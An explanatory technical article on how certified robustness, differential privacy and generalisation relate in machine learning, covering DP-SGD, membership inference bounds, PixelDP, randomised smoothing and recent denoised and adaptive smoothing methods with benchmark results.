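# Certified robustness, privacy and generalisation in machine learning: how the three connect and what guarantees exist

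## What robustness, privacy and generalisation guarantees each promise

Certified robustness, differential privacy and generalisation are properties of a machine-learning model or its training that researchers can prove instead of only testing for. A model is a function, such as one that takes a photograph and returns a label, and a training algorithm sets its internal numbers (its parameters) using a sample of examples. Certified robustness means that no small change to an input, even one chosen by an attacker, alters the model's answer. Differential privacy (DP) means that the training algorithm's output would have been about as likely if any one person's record had been different. Generalisation means that the model does about as well on new data as on the data it learned from.

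All three guarantees limit how much an output can change when an input changes, but they differ in which input changes. Robustness requires the label to stay the same when a single test input changes. Privacy requires the probability distribution over the algorithm's possible outputs to stay nearly the same when one training record changes. Generalisation requires the model's average loss (its penalty for wrong answers) to stay nearly the same when a fresh sample from the same source replaces the whole original sample.

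### Robust predictions and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. A proof that none exists must first specify which changes the attacker may make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define these as a set of allowed perturbations around each input. The usual set is a ball, which contains every input x′ within some distance r of the original x. In the ℓ2 norm, that distance is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and in the ℓ∞ norm it is the largest change to any single coordinate. The choice of norm matters because it determines which changes are allowed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 lets the attacker shift all of them by 0.01 at once, an ℓ2 distance of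 about 0.55. An ℓ2 limit of 0.55 lets the attacker put the entire change into one pixel.

A classifier h is robust at x with radius r if h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in the ball of radius r around x, and r is a certified radius if someone has proved this. The definition does not require h(x) to be correct, so a classifier that labels everything "cat" is robust at every input and radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with proven robustness at a stated radius. The proof covers only inputs inside the ball. Fog or a new camera can move an image much further than r, and Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that natural shifts in data need not fit the threat model behind a robustness guarantee.

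Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network harder to fool. Mądry and colleagues pose it as a min-max problem over the parameters θ and the perturbation u:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖u‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + u, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that gives the highest loss L on the example x with label y. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. The attack uses projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the ball, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the ball if the step went outside, and repeats.

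If adversarial training computed the inner maximum exactly, a loss near zero would prove that no allowed attack works. Projected gradient descent returns only the worst point it finds, so the loss there is a lower bound on the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. They concede that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. A certificate requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, which adversarial training does not provide.

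### Differential privacy

Take a randomised algorithm M, and two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record. Such a pair are neighbours. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, state the usual definition: M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. With δ = 0 (pure ε-DP) and ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely; at ε = 1, it can make an outcome up to about 2.7 times as likely. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) stress in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* that differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, not of a dataset.

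Two values of ε are directly comparable only if "differ in one record" means the same thing for both. Dong and colleagues replace one record with another, while *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adds or removes one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so ε-DP under the add-or-remove definition guarantees only 2ε-DP under the replacement definition.

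The term δ allows for rare failures and should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of rows in the dataset. OpenDP's *lecture 7 composition* gives the example of an algorithm that picks one row at random and publishes it in full, which is (0, 1/n)-private. Even when δ is small enough, Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that one (ε, δ) pair is compatible with two very different kinds of failure. Privacy may degrade gradually in the bad cases, or the algorithm may reveal the secret entirely with probability δ.

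DP also allows people to learn facts about the population. A study showing that smoking causes cancer can raise a smoker's insurance premium whether or not that smoker took part. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed DP, according to NIST, the US standards institute. NIST wrote guidelines on DP because vendors' claims about it lacked a common standard.

### A noisy average over 1,000 people

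Suppose 1,000 people each hold a number between 0 and 100, and an analyst wants to publish the average. Replacing one person's number moves the average by at most 100/1,000 = 0.1, which is called the sensitivity of the statistic. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is the sensitivity divided by a chosen privacy parameter μ. With a standard deviation of 0.4, μ is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The published average is typically off by less than half a point. An attacker who knows the other 999 numbers and wants to tell apart two possible values for the last one must distinguish between two bell curves whose centres are at most a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

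How well could that attacker tell the curves apart? Dong and colleagues build their definition of privacy, f-DP, on this question. Their trade-off function gives, for each false-positive rate α, the lowest false-negative rate that any test can reach. An algorithm is f-DP if the trade-off function of every pair of neighbours lies on or above the curve f. For Gaussian noise the curve is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

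where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An algorithm that meets this curve is μ-GDP (Gaussian differentially private). In the example, an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms misses at least 92% of the real cases; blind guessing would miss 95%. Dong and colleagues regard μ up to 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%.

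The same mechanism also satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) guarantees, its privacy profile, which lists the smallest valid δ for each ε. For Gaussian noise Dong and colleagues give it exactly:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

With μ = 0.25, this gives δ ≈ 0.10 for ε = 0, about 0.003 for ε = 0.5, and about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for ε = 1. All three pairs are true of the same noisy average, but with 1,000 people only the last has an acceptable δ, so an analyst would quote that one. Quoting it alone loses information, because a reader could deduce from (1, 3 × 10⁻⁶) only that the attacker misses at least 86% at a 5% false-alarm rate. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends reporting μ to avoid this loss, and found that in many practical cases μ carries almost the same information as the full profile.

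Rényi DP, Mironov's definition, measures the gap between two output distributions P and Q with the Rényi divergence of order λ > 1:

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^λ]

An algorithm is (λ, ε)-Rényi private if the Rényi divergence of order λ between its output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets is at most ε. As λ goes to infinity, the definition becomes pure ε-DP. For finite λ, it implies (ε + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1), δ)-DP. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026) still uses this conversion, although it gives a slightly larger ε than necessary. For the noisy average, the best order (about 21) gives ε ≈ 1.29 at δ = 3 × 10⁻⁶, while the exact value is 1.

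### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Once the noise is added, no computation on the output alone can weaken the privacy guarantee. This is called the post-processing property. The analyst may round the noisy average, plot it or feed it to another program, as long as nobody goes back to the raw data.

Going back costs more. Composition is the rule for adding up the loss, and *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) likens it to dividing a money budget among the parts of a system. In the basic rule the ε's and δ's of successive releases simply add. A sharper theorem, which Mironov restates, makes k releases of an (ε, δ)-private algorithm (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private for any δ′ > 0, with

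ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the basic rule gives a total ε of 10. The sharper rule gives about 5.9 but adds a δ′ of 10⁻⁵. Rényi DP is popular for tracking the total privacy loss because losses at any fixed order add, and the total is converted to (ε, δ) only once, at the end.

Group privacy covers several records that change together, such as those of a household, or those that one attacker has planted. If an algorithm is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for k records it is

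(kε, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ)-private

and the exponential factor makes this collapse quickly. Ten people in the noisy average, starting from (1, 3 × 10⁻⁶), get ε = 10 and δ ≈ 0.24, which is close to no protection. Dong and colleagues prove a gentler rule for Gaussian DP, under which μ becomes kμ. Ten people then have μ = 2.5, and the profile at ε = 10 puts δ at about 0.0013. That is still weak, but much of the apparent collapse came from the two-number summary and not from the mechanism.

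### Private training with DP-SGD

A neural network's final parameters depend on each training record in ways that nobody can bound tightly, so noise on the finished model would have to cover an absurd worst case. Abadi and colleagues put the noise inside training instead. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, on a few examples and moves the parameters the other way. Their private version, DP-SGD, runs as follows:

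1. Pick each of the N training examples independently with probability L/N, which gives a group of about L.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a threshold C, scale it down to length C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
5. Move the parameters a small step against this noisy average.
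6. Record the privacy cost, and repeat for T steps.

Gradients have no natural maximum size, so private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum size C. One example can then move the sum by at most C, just as the 0-to-100 range limited how far one value could move the average. Non-private training often clips too, but usually after averaging, which doesn't limit how much any one example contributes.

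Each step is then a Gaussian mechanism. Most steps skip any given record, which strengthens the privacy guarantee, and composition extends the guarantee to the whole run. The resulting ε depends heavily on the accounting method. For groups of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtain ε ≈ 9.34 from the older strong composition theorem. With the same model and noise, they obtain ε ≈ 1.26 from the tighter analysis of their moments accountant, a forerunner of Rényi accounting. The guarantee holds against an attacker who reads the final parameters and controls all the training data except the record in question.

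### Generalisation and stability

Let f(w; z) be the loss of a model w on an example z. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, define the true risk (or population risk) as the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution 𝒟 that produced the data, and the empirical risk as the average loss on the n training examples:

R[w] = E_{z∼𝒟} f(w; z) and R_S[w] = (1/n) · Σ f(w; zᵢ)

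The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the empirical risk, R[w] − R_S[w]. A model that memorises its training set and guesses elsewhere has zero empirical risk but a high true risk. Nobody can measure the true risk directly, so theorists look for properties of the training algorithm that keep the gap small.

Algorithmic stability is such a property, and it connects generalisation to the other two guarantees. An algorithm is β-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the resulting model's expected loss on any example by at most β. Hardt and colleagues show that the expected gap between true and empirical risk is then at most β. If we retrain with a fresh example in place of a training example zᵢ, then zᵢ is new data to the retrained model, but by stability the retrained model's expected loss on zᵢ is within β of the original model's. When we average over all training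 examples and all samples, the original model's losses give the expected empirical risk and the retrained models' losses give the expected true risk.

Uniform stability measures the worst case over datasets. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also defines an average version, which equals the expected generalisation gap exactly but is harder to work with. The worst case can often be bounded. For SGD on a smooth, convex loss with Lipschitz constant L (the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input) and small enough steps, Hardt and colleagues prove that β is at most 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes. With L = 1, 50,000 examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that bound is 0.004. The Lipschitz condition caps each example's gradient, much as clipping does in DP-SGD. The proof does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex,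 and Zhao notes that generalisation bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

DP is a stronger kind of stability, since it restricts the entire output distribution and not only the loss, and bounds on the gap follow from it. The reverse does not hold. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a game that formalises membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training set. A referee trains a model on a random sample, then flips a coin to decide whether to draw a record from the training set or from the general population. The attacker sees the record and the model and guesses where the record came from. The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so blind guessing scores 0 and always guessing correctly scores 1.

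Yeom and colleagues show that a generalisation gap is sufficient for a membership inference attack, but not necessary. If the loss never exceeds B and the average gap between training and test loss is g, a simple attacker correctly guesses whether a record was in the training data with probability (g/B + 1)/2, or 60% for a gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy. They also construct a training algorithm that is almost as stable as an ordinary one but whose models reveal exactly which records were in the training data.

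DP does rule out such leaks. Yeom and colleagues bound the attacker's advantage under ε-DP by e^ε − 1, which is vacuous once ε exceeds 0.69. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the tight bound, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 with negligible δ. This agrees with *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022), which caps the attacker's success rate at 1/(1 + e^−ε), or 73% at ε = 1. For the noisy average, which has a nominal ε of 1, the exact Gaussian curve limits the advantage to only 0.10, a success rate of 55%.

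### Where robustness and privacy coincide

A classifier can also be random. It may add noise to an image x before answering, so that its output is a probability distribution M(x) over labels. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) calls such a classifier robust if, for all but a share γ of inputs x, the Rényi divergence D_λ(M(x′), M(x)) is at most ε for every x′ within distance r of x. The paper also defines Rényi DP for an arbitrary distance, requiring the same divergence to be at most ε for every pair of inputs within r of each other. When γ is zero, the two definitions coincide, except on inputs that have probability zero.

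The equivalence follows directly from the definitions, so it adds no new bound. But it means that noise mechanisms from privacy research can serve as defences against adversarial examples, as in the image classifier PixelDP. PixelDP needs one more step, because two nearby distributions can still have different top labels if the leading labels are nearly tied.

However, the two guarantees use different notions of distance. Standard DP compares datasets that differ in one record, no matter how much that record changes, while robustness concerns how far the pixels of one image have moved. Training a network with DP-SGD therefore does not by itself give it a certified radius. The noise is added during training, and the network's predictions on a test image may be as sensitive to small changes as any other network's.

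The guarantees also differ in which cases they cover. DP holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so an analyst can state ε before seeing any data. Pinot and colleagues' definition of robustness allows failure on up to a share γ of inputs. A robustness certificate usually applies to one input at a time, so the certified radius can vary between inputs, and some may have none.

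## Certifying an image classifier with noise, from PixelDP to adaptive smoothing

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, which treats an image as a database and each pixel as a record, so that a slightly edited image is a neighbouring dataset. The resulting guarantee does not protect the training data. PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on a network large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

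### The PixelDP condition

Let A be a randomised scoring function that takes an image x, adds noise somewhere in its computation, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for every label, with the scores summing to 1. Suppose A is (ε, δ)-private for all pairs of images x and x′ within distance L of each other, measured in ℓ2 or another norm. The classifier returns the label with the highest expected score over the noise.

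Differential privacy limits probabilities, but this classifier compares expectations, so Lecuyer and colleagues first carry the guarantee over. For any one label's score, which we also write A(x), they prove

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ

The expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that it exceeds t. "The score exceeds t" is an event, so the definition of DP applies at each threshold:

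E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ Pr[A(x) > t] dt ≤ ∫₀¹ (e^ε · Pr[A(x′) > t] + δ) dt = e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ

Now let p₊ be the expected score of the winning label at x, and p₋ the highest expected score of any other label. The bound holds in both directions, because x and x′ are neighbours of each other. Applied to the winner, it shows that the winner's expected score at x′ is at least (p₊ − δ)/e^ε. Applied to a rival, with x and x′ swapped, it shows that the rival's expected score at x′ is at most e^ε · p₋ + δ. The winner stays ahead on every image within distance L if the lower bound exceeds the upper one, which rearranges to

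p₊ > e^(2ε) · p₋ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

This is the certification condition. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that the test is exact for any δ, because δ is only a number in an inequality about expectations, not the probability that the certificate fails. A δ of 0.2 would be far too large for a medical database, but here it only means that the top label needs a wider lead.

To make the scores private, PixelDP adds Laplace or Gaussian noise at the input or after an early layer of the network. The noise's standard deviation is proportional to L and to the sensitivity of the computation before the noise. This sensitivity is 1 at the input, but adding noise after a layer requires a limit on how much the layer can magnify a change. Everything after the noise is post-processing, so the later layers can have any size and design. The other certified defences available in 2018 depended on the network's internals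 and had been tried only on small networks.

### A larger radius from the same noise

A year later, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the noise and dropped the privacy analysis. Randomised smoothing starts from any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g classifies many copies of x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel, and returns the most frequent label. Let p₊ now be the probability that f returns the most frequent label on a noisy copy, and p₋ the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label everywhere within ℓ2 distance

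r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋))

The proof is short when there are only two labels. All we know about f is that it returns the winning label with probability p₊ on noisy copies of x. For a given perturbation u, the worst case is the classifier that fits this description but returns the label least often on noisy copies of x + u. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test between two distributions, this classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to u. Even this classifier returns the label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − ‖u‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖u‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p₊). The general formula gives the same radius for two labels, because then p₋ = 1 − p₊.

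The worst-case classifier also shows that the formula is tight. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any perturbation longer than r, some base classifier has exactly these probabilities at x, but its smoothed version classifies the perturbed image differently. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about f.

Differential privacy can give the same radius if one uses the whole trade-off function instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) showed this using the f-DP of Dong and colleagues. For two images x and x′ a distance r apart, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = r/σ, and computing the label from the noisy image is post-processing. Any test that uses the label to guess whether the image was x or x′ therefore has error rates on or above the curve G_μ.

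Consider a test that answers "x′" whenever the label is not the winner's. Its false-positive rate is 1 − p₊. Its false-negative rate is the probability of the winning label at x′, so that probability is at least

G_μ(1 − p₊) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − μ)

A test that answers "x′" whenever the label is a particular rival has a false-positive rate of at most p₋ and misses with probability at least G_μ(p₋). The rival's probability at x′ is therefore at most

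1 − G_μ(p₋) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₋) + μ)

The top class remains the most probable as long as Φ⁻¹(p₊) − μ exceeds Φ⁻¹(p₋) + μ. Substituting μ = r/σ and solving for r gives Cohen and colleagues' formula. The argument also works for other kinds of noise. If a mechanism is f-DP, the prediction is safe whenever f(1 − p₊) ≥ 1 − f(p₋).

### Both certificates on one input

For a hypothetical input with σ = 0.5, p₊ = 0.99 and p₋ = 0.01, the tight formula gives a radius of 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

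For the PixelDP condition we must choose an ε, say 1. The condition becomes 0.99 > 0.074 + 3.72δ, so δ may be as large as 0.246. The classic calibration of the Gaussian mechanism guarantees (ε, δ)-privacy for changes up to

L = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

which here is 0.5/1.80, or about 0.28. The noise and the votes are the same, yet the certified radius is about a quarter as large.

Much of the loss comes from the calibration formula, a convenient upper bound that is loose when δ is this large. Under the exact privacy profile of Gaussian noise, δ reaches 0.246 at ε = 1 only when μ is about 1.31, which corresponds to a radius of 0.66. Other values of ε hardly improve the radius.

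The rest comes from how the condition uses the privacy guarantee. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.246, the rival's probability can rise from 0.01 to at most 0.274, so with only two labels the winner must keep at least 0.726. The PixelDP condition instead bounds the winner directly by (0.99 − 0.246)/e, which gives only 0.274. This bound is looser because dividing a probability near 1 by e^ε changes it far more than multiplying a probability near 0 by e^ε. If we bound the rival and give the winner the remainder, the radius at ε = 1 grows to 0.95. Choosing ε ≈ 2.71, where the (ε, δ) guarantee touches the Gaussian trade-off curve at the point that determines the radius, increases it to 1.16. Differential privacy was therefore a sound tool, and the radius shrank because one (ε, δ) pair and a crude calibration replaced the full curve.

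### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p₊ exactly for a neural network, so a certificate relies on sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p₊ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use one minus this bound as the upper bound on p₋.
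4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 must use fresh copies because the candidate may have won the vote in step 1 partly by luck. For the invented input, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 would give a lower bound of about 0.989 and a radius of about 1.145 instead of 1.163. The stated radius also has a 0.1% chance, over the random noise, of being too large.

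Even a unanimous vote supports only a limited radius. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the best lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed failure probability. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. At σ = 0.5, no image can be certified beyond a radius of 1.91, even if the base classifier returns the same label for every input. The limit is 3.20σ with 10,000 copies and only 4.35σ with 1,000,000. Certified accuracy therefore falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at this limit.

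In 2019 one certificate took 15 seconds on a small image and 110 seconds on an ImageNet photograph. Returning a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit abstention, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the top class barely ahead. The sampled classifier then often abstains even though the ideal smoothed classifier would still be right.

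The theorem makes no assumption about f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. Ordinary networks are trained without noisy images, so PixelDP and Cohen's classifiers are both trained with Gaussian noise added to the images. More noise permits larger radii but destroys detail, so fewer images are classified correctly.

### Denoisers and the scores they reached

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided the special training by removing the noise before classification. Their denoiser is a diffusion model, an image-generating network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. The method finds the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy copy to fit, denoises it and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together serve as the base classifier f in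 the proof, so the radius formula stays the same.

A diffusion model normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was faster. It was also more accurate, because each further step adds a little new noise and lets the model add detail that was not in the original image and may belong to another class.

However, denoising is imperfect, so the classifier receives images that differ from those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace this difference to the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. They adapt adversarial training to this error by searching, for each training image, for noise that gives the classifier a high loss after denoising, and then fine-tuning the classifier on the denoised images.

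The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several ℓ2 radii, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. A perturbation of radius 1.0 can change one pixel value over its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255 each.

| Smoothed classifier | CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 |
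|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues, 2018 | 22 | 2 | – | 16 | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61 | 43 | 22 | 49 | 37 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 | 71.1 | 54.3 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 |

Each paper picks the best noise level for each radius, so a row combines results from more than one classifier. The 2025 ImageNet scores come from only 100 images, so their standard error is more than four percentage points and the lead of 74% over 71.1% could be chance. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran a fine-tuned version of the 2022 method themselves and got 68% and 59%. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 method still leads at small radii, possibly because its classifier was pretrained on a much larger image collection and the 2025 classifier is a smaller network.

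The 2025 method does better at large radii. At radius 3.0 it certifies 29% of ImageNet images, compared with 13.1% for Carlini and colleagues and 23.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Hedayatnia and colleagues described their results in September 2025 as a new state of the art, but other work from that year used different models and test samples, so it isn't clear that the last row is the best result.

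Denoising also adds computation. Some methods run the diffusion model many times per noisy copy and take a vote. One of them, DensePure, needs 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead train one network to give similar internal representations to an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to label noisy images in a single pass. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

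### Attacks that change every pixel

The radius so far is an ℓ2 distance. A change of r∞ in each of d pixel values is a distance of √d · r∞ in that norm, so an ℓ2 certificate covers ℓ∞ changes only up to

r∞ = r/√d

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, so the radius of 1.16 from the invented input shrinks to 0.021, or about five of the 255 brightness levels. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, d is 150,528 and the same radius shrinks to 0.003, less than one level.

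Lyu and colleagues cite results from 2020 and 2021 by Blum, Kumar, Wu and their respective co-authors showing that the factor √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. Gaussian noise also performs well in practice compared with alternatives designed for ℓ∞.

Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. Averaging a 4-by-4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image with four times the side length can stay recognisable under about four times the σ, if the additional pixels are redundant. The ℓ2 radius then grows in proportion to √d, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking.

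### Several looks at the same image

A classifier could first find the part of the image that matters, then use only that part, with less noise, to choose a label. An attacker can influence the choice of region as well as the final label, so a proof must cover both. Some earlier defences that adapted to their input had no valid proof of this kind. Composition provides one because it holds even when each noisy computation depends on the results of earlier ones.

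For Gaussian mechanisms the squares of the μ's add. If step i uses noise σᵢ, then moving the image by r gives a total of μ = r · √(Σ 1/σᵢ²), and the certified radius becomes

r = (Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋)) / (2 · √(Σ 1/σᵢ²))

Two looks with σ = 0.707 each therefore give the same certificate as one look with σ = 0.5, for the same vote. Without adaptation, averaging two independent noisy copies with σ = 0.707 also gives one copy with σ = 0.5, so letting the second look depend on the first does not reduce the certified radius.

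Lyu and colleagues use this against ℓ∞ attacks. The first step adds noise to a copy of the image, and a network uses that copy to compute a mask w, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise. An attacker who can change each value by up to r∞ can move the masked image by at most ‖w‖₂ · r∞, instead of √d · r∞, so the noise in the second step can shrink by the factor ‖w‖₂/√d. If the mask keeps a quarter of the values and blanks out the rest, the noise is halved, even on the values it keeps. The final classifier takes a weighted average of the two noisy images as input.

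The same mask would not help against an ℓ2 attacker, who could spend the whole allowance on pixels that the mask keeps.

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images onto larger photographs, at random positions along the edges. The background contains no information about the label, but it raises d. With backgrounds of 96 by 96 pixels and the strongest noise, the adaptive classifier correctly classified 56.3% of unattacked images, compared with 41.3% for the best alternative and 33.8% for ordinary smoothing. Without a background, the adaptive classifier had little to remove, and at moderate noise a fixed mask did slightly better. These tests used 200 images, and the adaptive method took 26 seconds per certificate instead of 12.

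In a more natural test on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the classifier had to decide whether the mouth was slightly open. The mouth is a small part of the picture, and its position varied from image to image. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, about one brightness level, rose from 45.0% to 79.3%, and accuracy on unattacked images rose from 91.0% to 94.3%.

The gains were much smaller on unmodified ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% at radius 0.001 with σ = 0.5, and from 21.7% to 23.1% at radius 0.005 with σ = 1. The method helps when the useful region is small and the mask network can find it under heavy noise, but many ImageNet photographs have less irrelevant area to discard.

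### Adapting the noise and the votes

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends composition from two steps to the many steps of a diffusion model. The process starts from pure noise, and each step steers the emerging picture slightly towards the real image. Each of these steps is a Gaussian mechanism whose noise can depend on earlier steps. A privacy filter limits the steering. This accounting rule stops access to the real image before the sum of the squared μ's exceeds a preset budget.

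They measured the share of 250 ImageNet images that received the correct label and a certificate of any size. At σ = 2, their method with five votes per noisy copy reached 32.0%, against 26.8% for the single-step denoiser of Carlini and colleagues. DensePure with five votes reached 31.2%, which is too close to 32.0% to distinguish the two methods on so few images. At σ = 1, the single-step denoiser scored higher than their method, 62.0% to 60.4%. Steering thus seems useful mainly under very strong noise.

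The noise level σ can also be chosen separately for each image. The ordinary proof assumes one σ for all images. If σ varies, an attacker might push an image across a boundary where it changes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ needs to be constant only within the region being certified. The method smooths a separate network that picks σ, which gives a radius within which that choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using that σ and has its own radius. The whole system is certified for the smaller of the two radii, and the failure probabilities of the two certificates add. Sun, Mao and Vechev also checked the proofs by computer in the proof language Lean.

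On CIFAR-10 the method certifies 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 34.2% at 0.75, against 39.2% and 28.5% for an earlier method that adapts its noise. In the same experiments, ordinary denoised smoothing with a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at those radii, reaching 49.5% and 38.2%, but it certified nothing at 1.75, where the adaptive system certified 8.8%. A single adaptive system therefore covers a wider range of radii but certifies fewer images at some of them. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

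A third way to adapt is to discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count only the remaining votes. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the ordinary radius formula can then overstate the safe distance. If the filter discards nine copies out of ten, and 90% of the remaining copies are labelled "cat", only 9% of all copies are both kept and labelled "cat". The Gaussian argument limits how fast that 9% can change as the image changes, but it does not limit the 90% in the same way, because the number of remaining copies also changes.

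Their simplest counterexample has one pixel and two labels, with the true decision boundary 0.1 away. Applying the formula to the surviving votes certifies a distance of 0.19, which is too large. Using each label's share of all copies, including those the filter discarded, gives exactly 0.1. This correction works for any fixed filter and needs no extra runs of the model. If the set of inputs that the filter keeps is convex, with no holes or dents, the surviving votes can be used without correction.

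Sampling remains the main practical obstacle, and Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of it in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They approximate the network near the image by a linear function, so they can estimate the effect of the noise from one pass. They then sample from the estimated distribution of label probabilities, which takes little compute. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this is up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. However, the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Their reported accuracies therefore cannot be ranked with those in the table, which are based on votes from the network itself.

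## Certificates without randomness from Lipschitz networks and bound propagation

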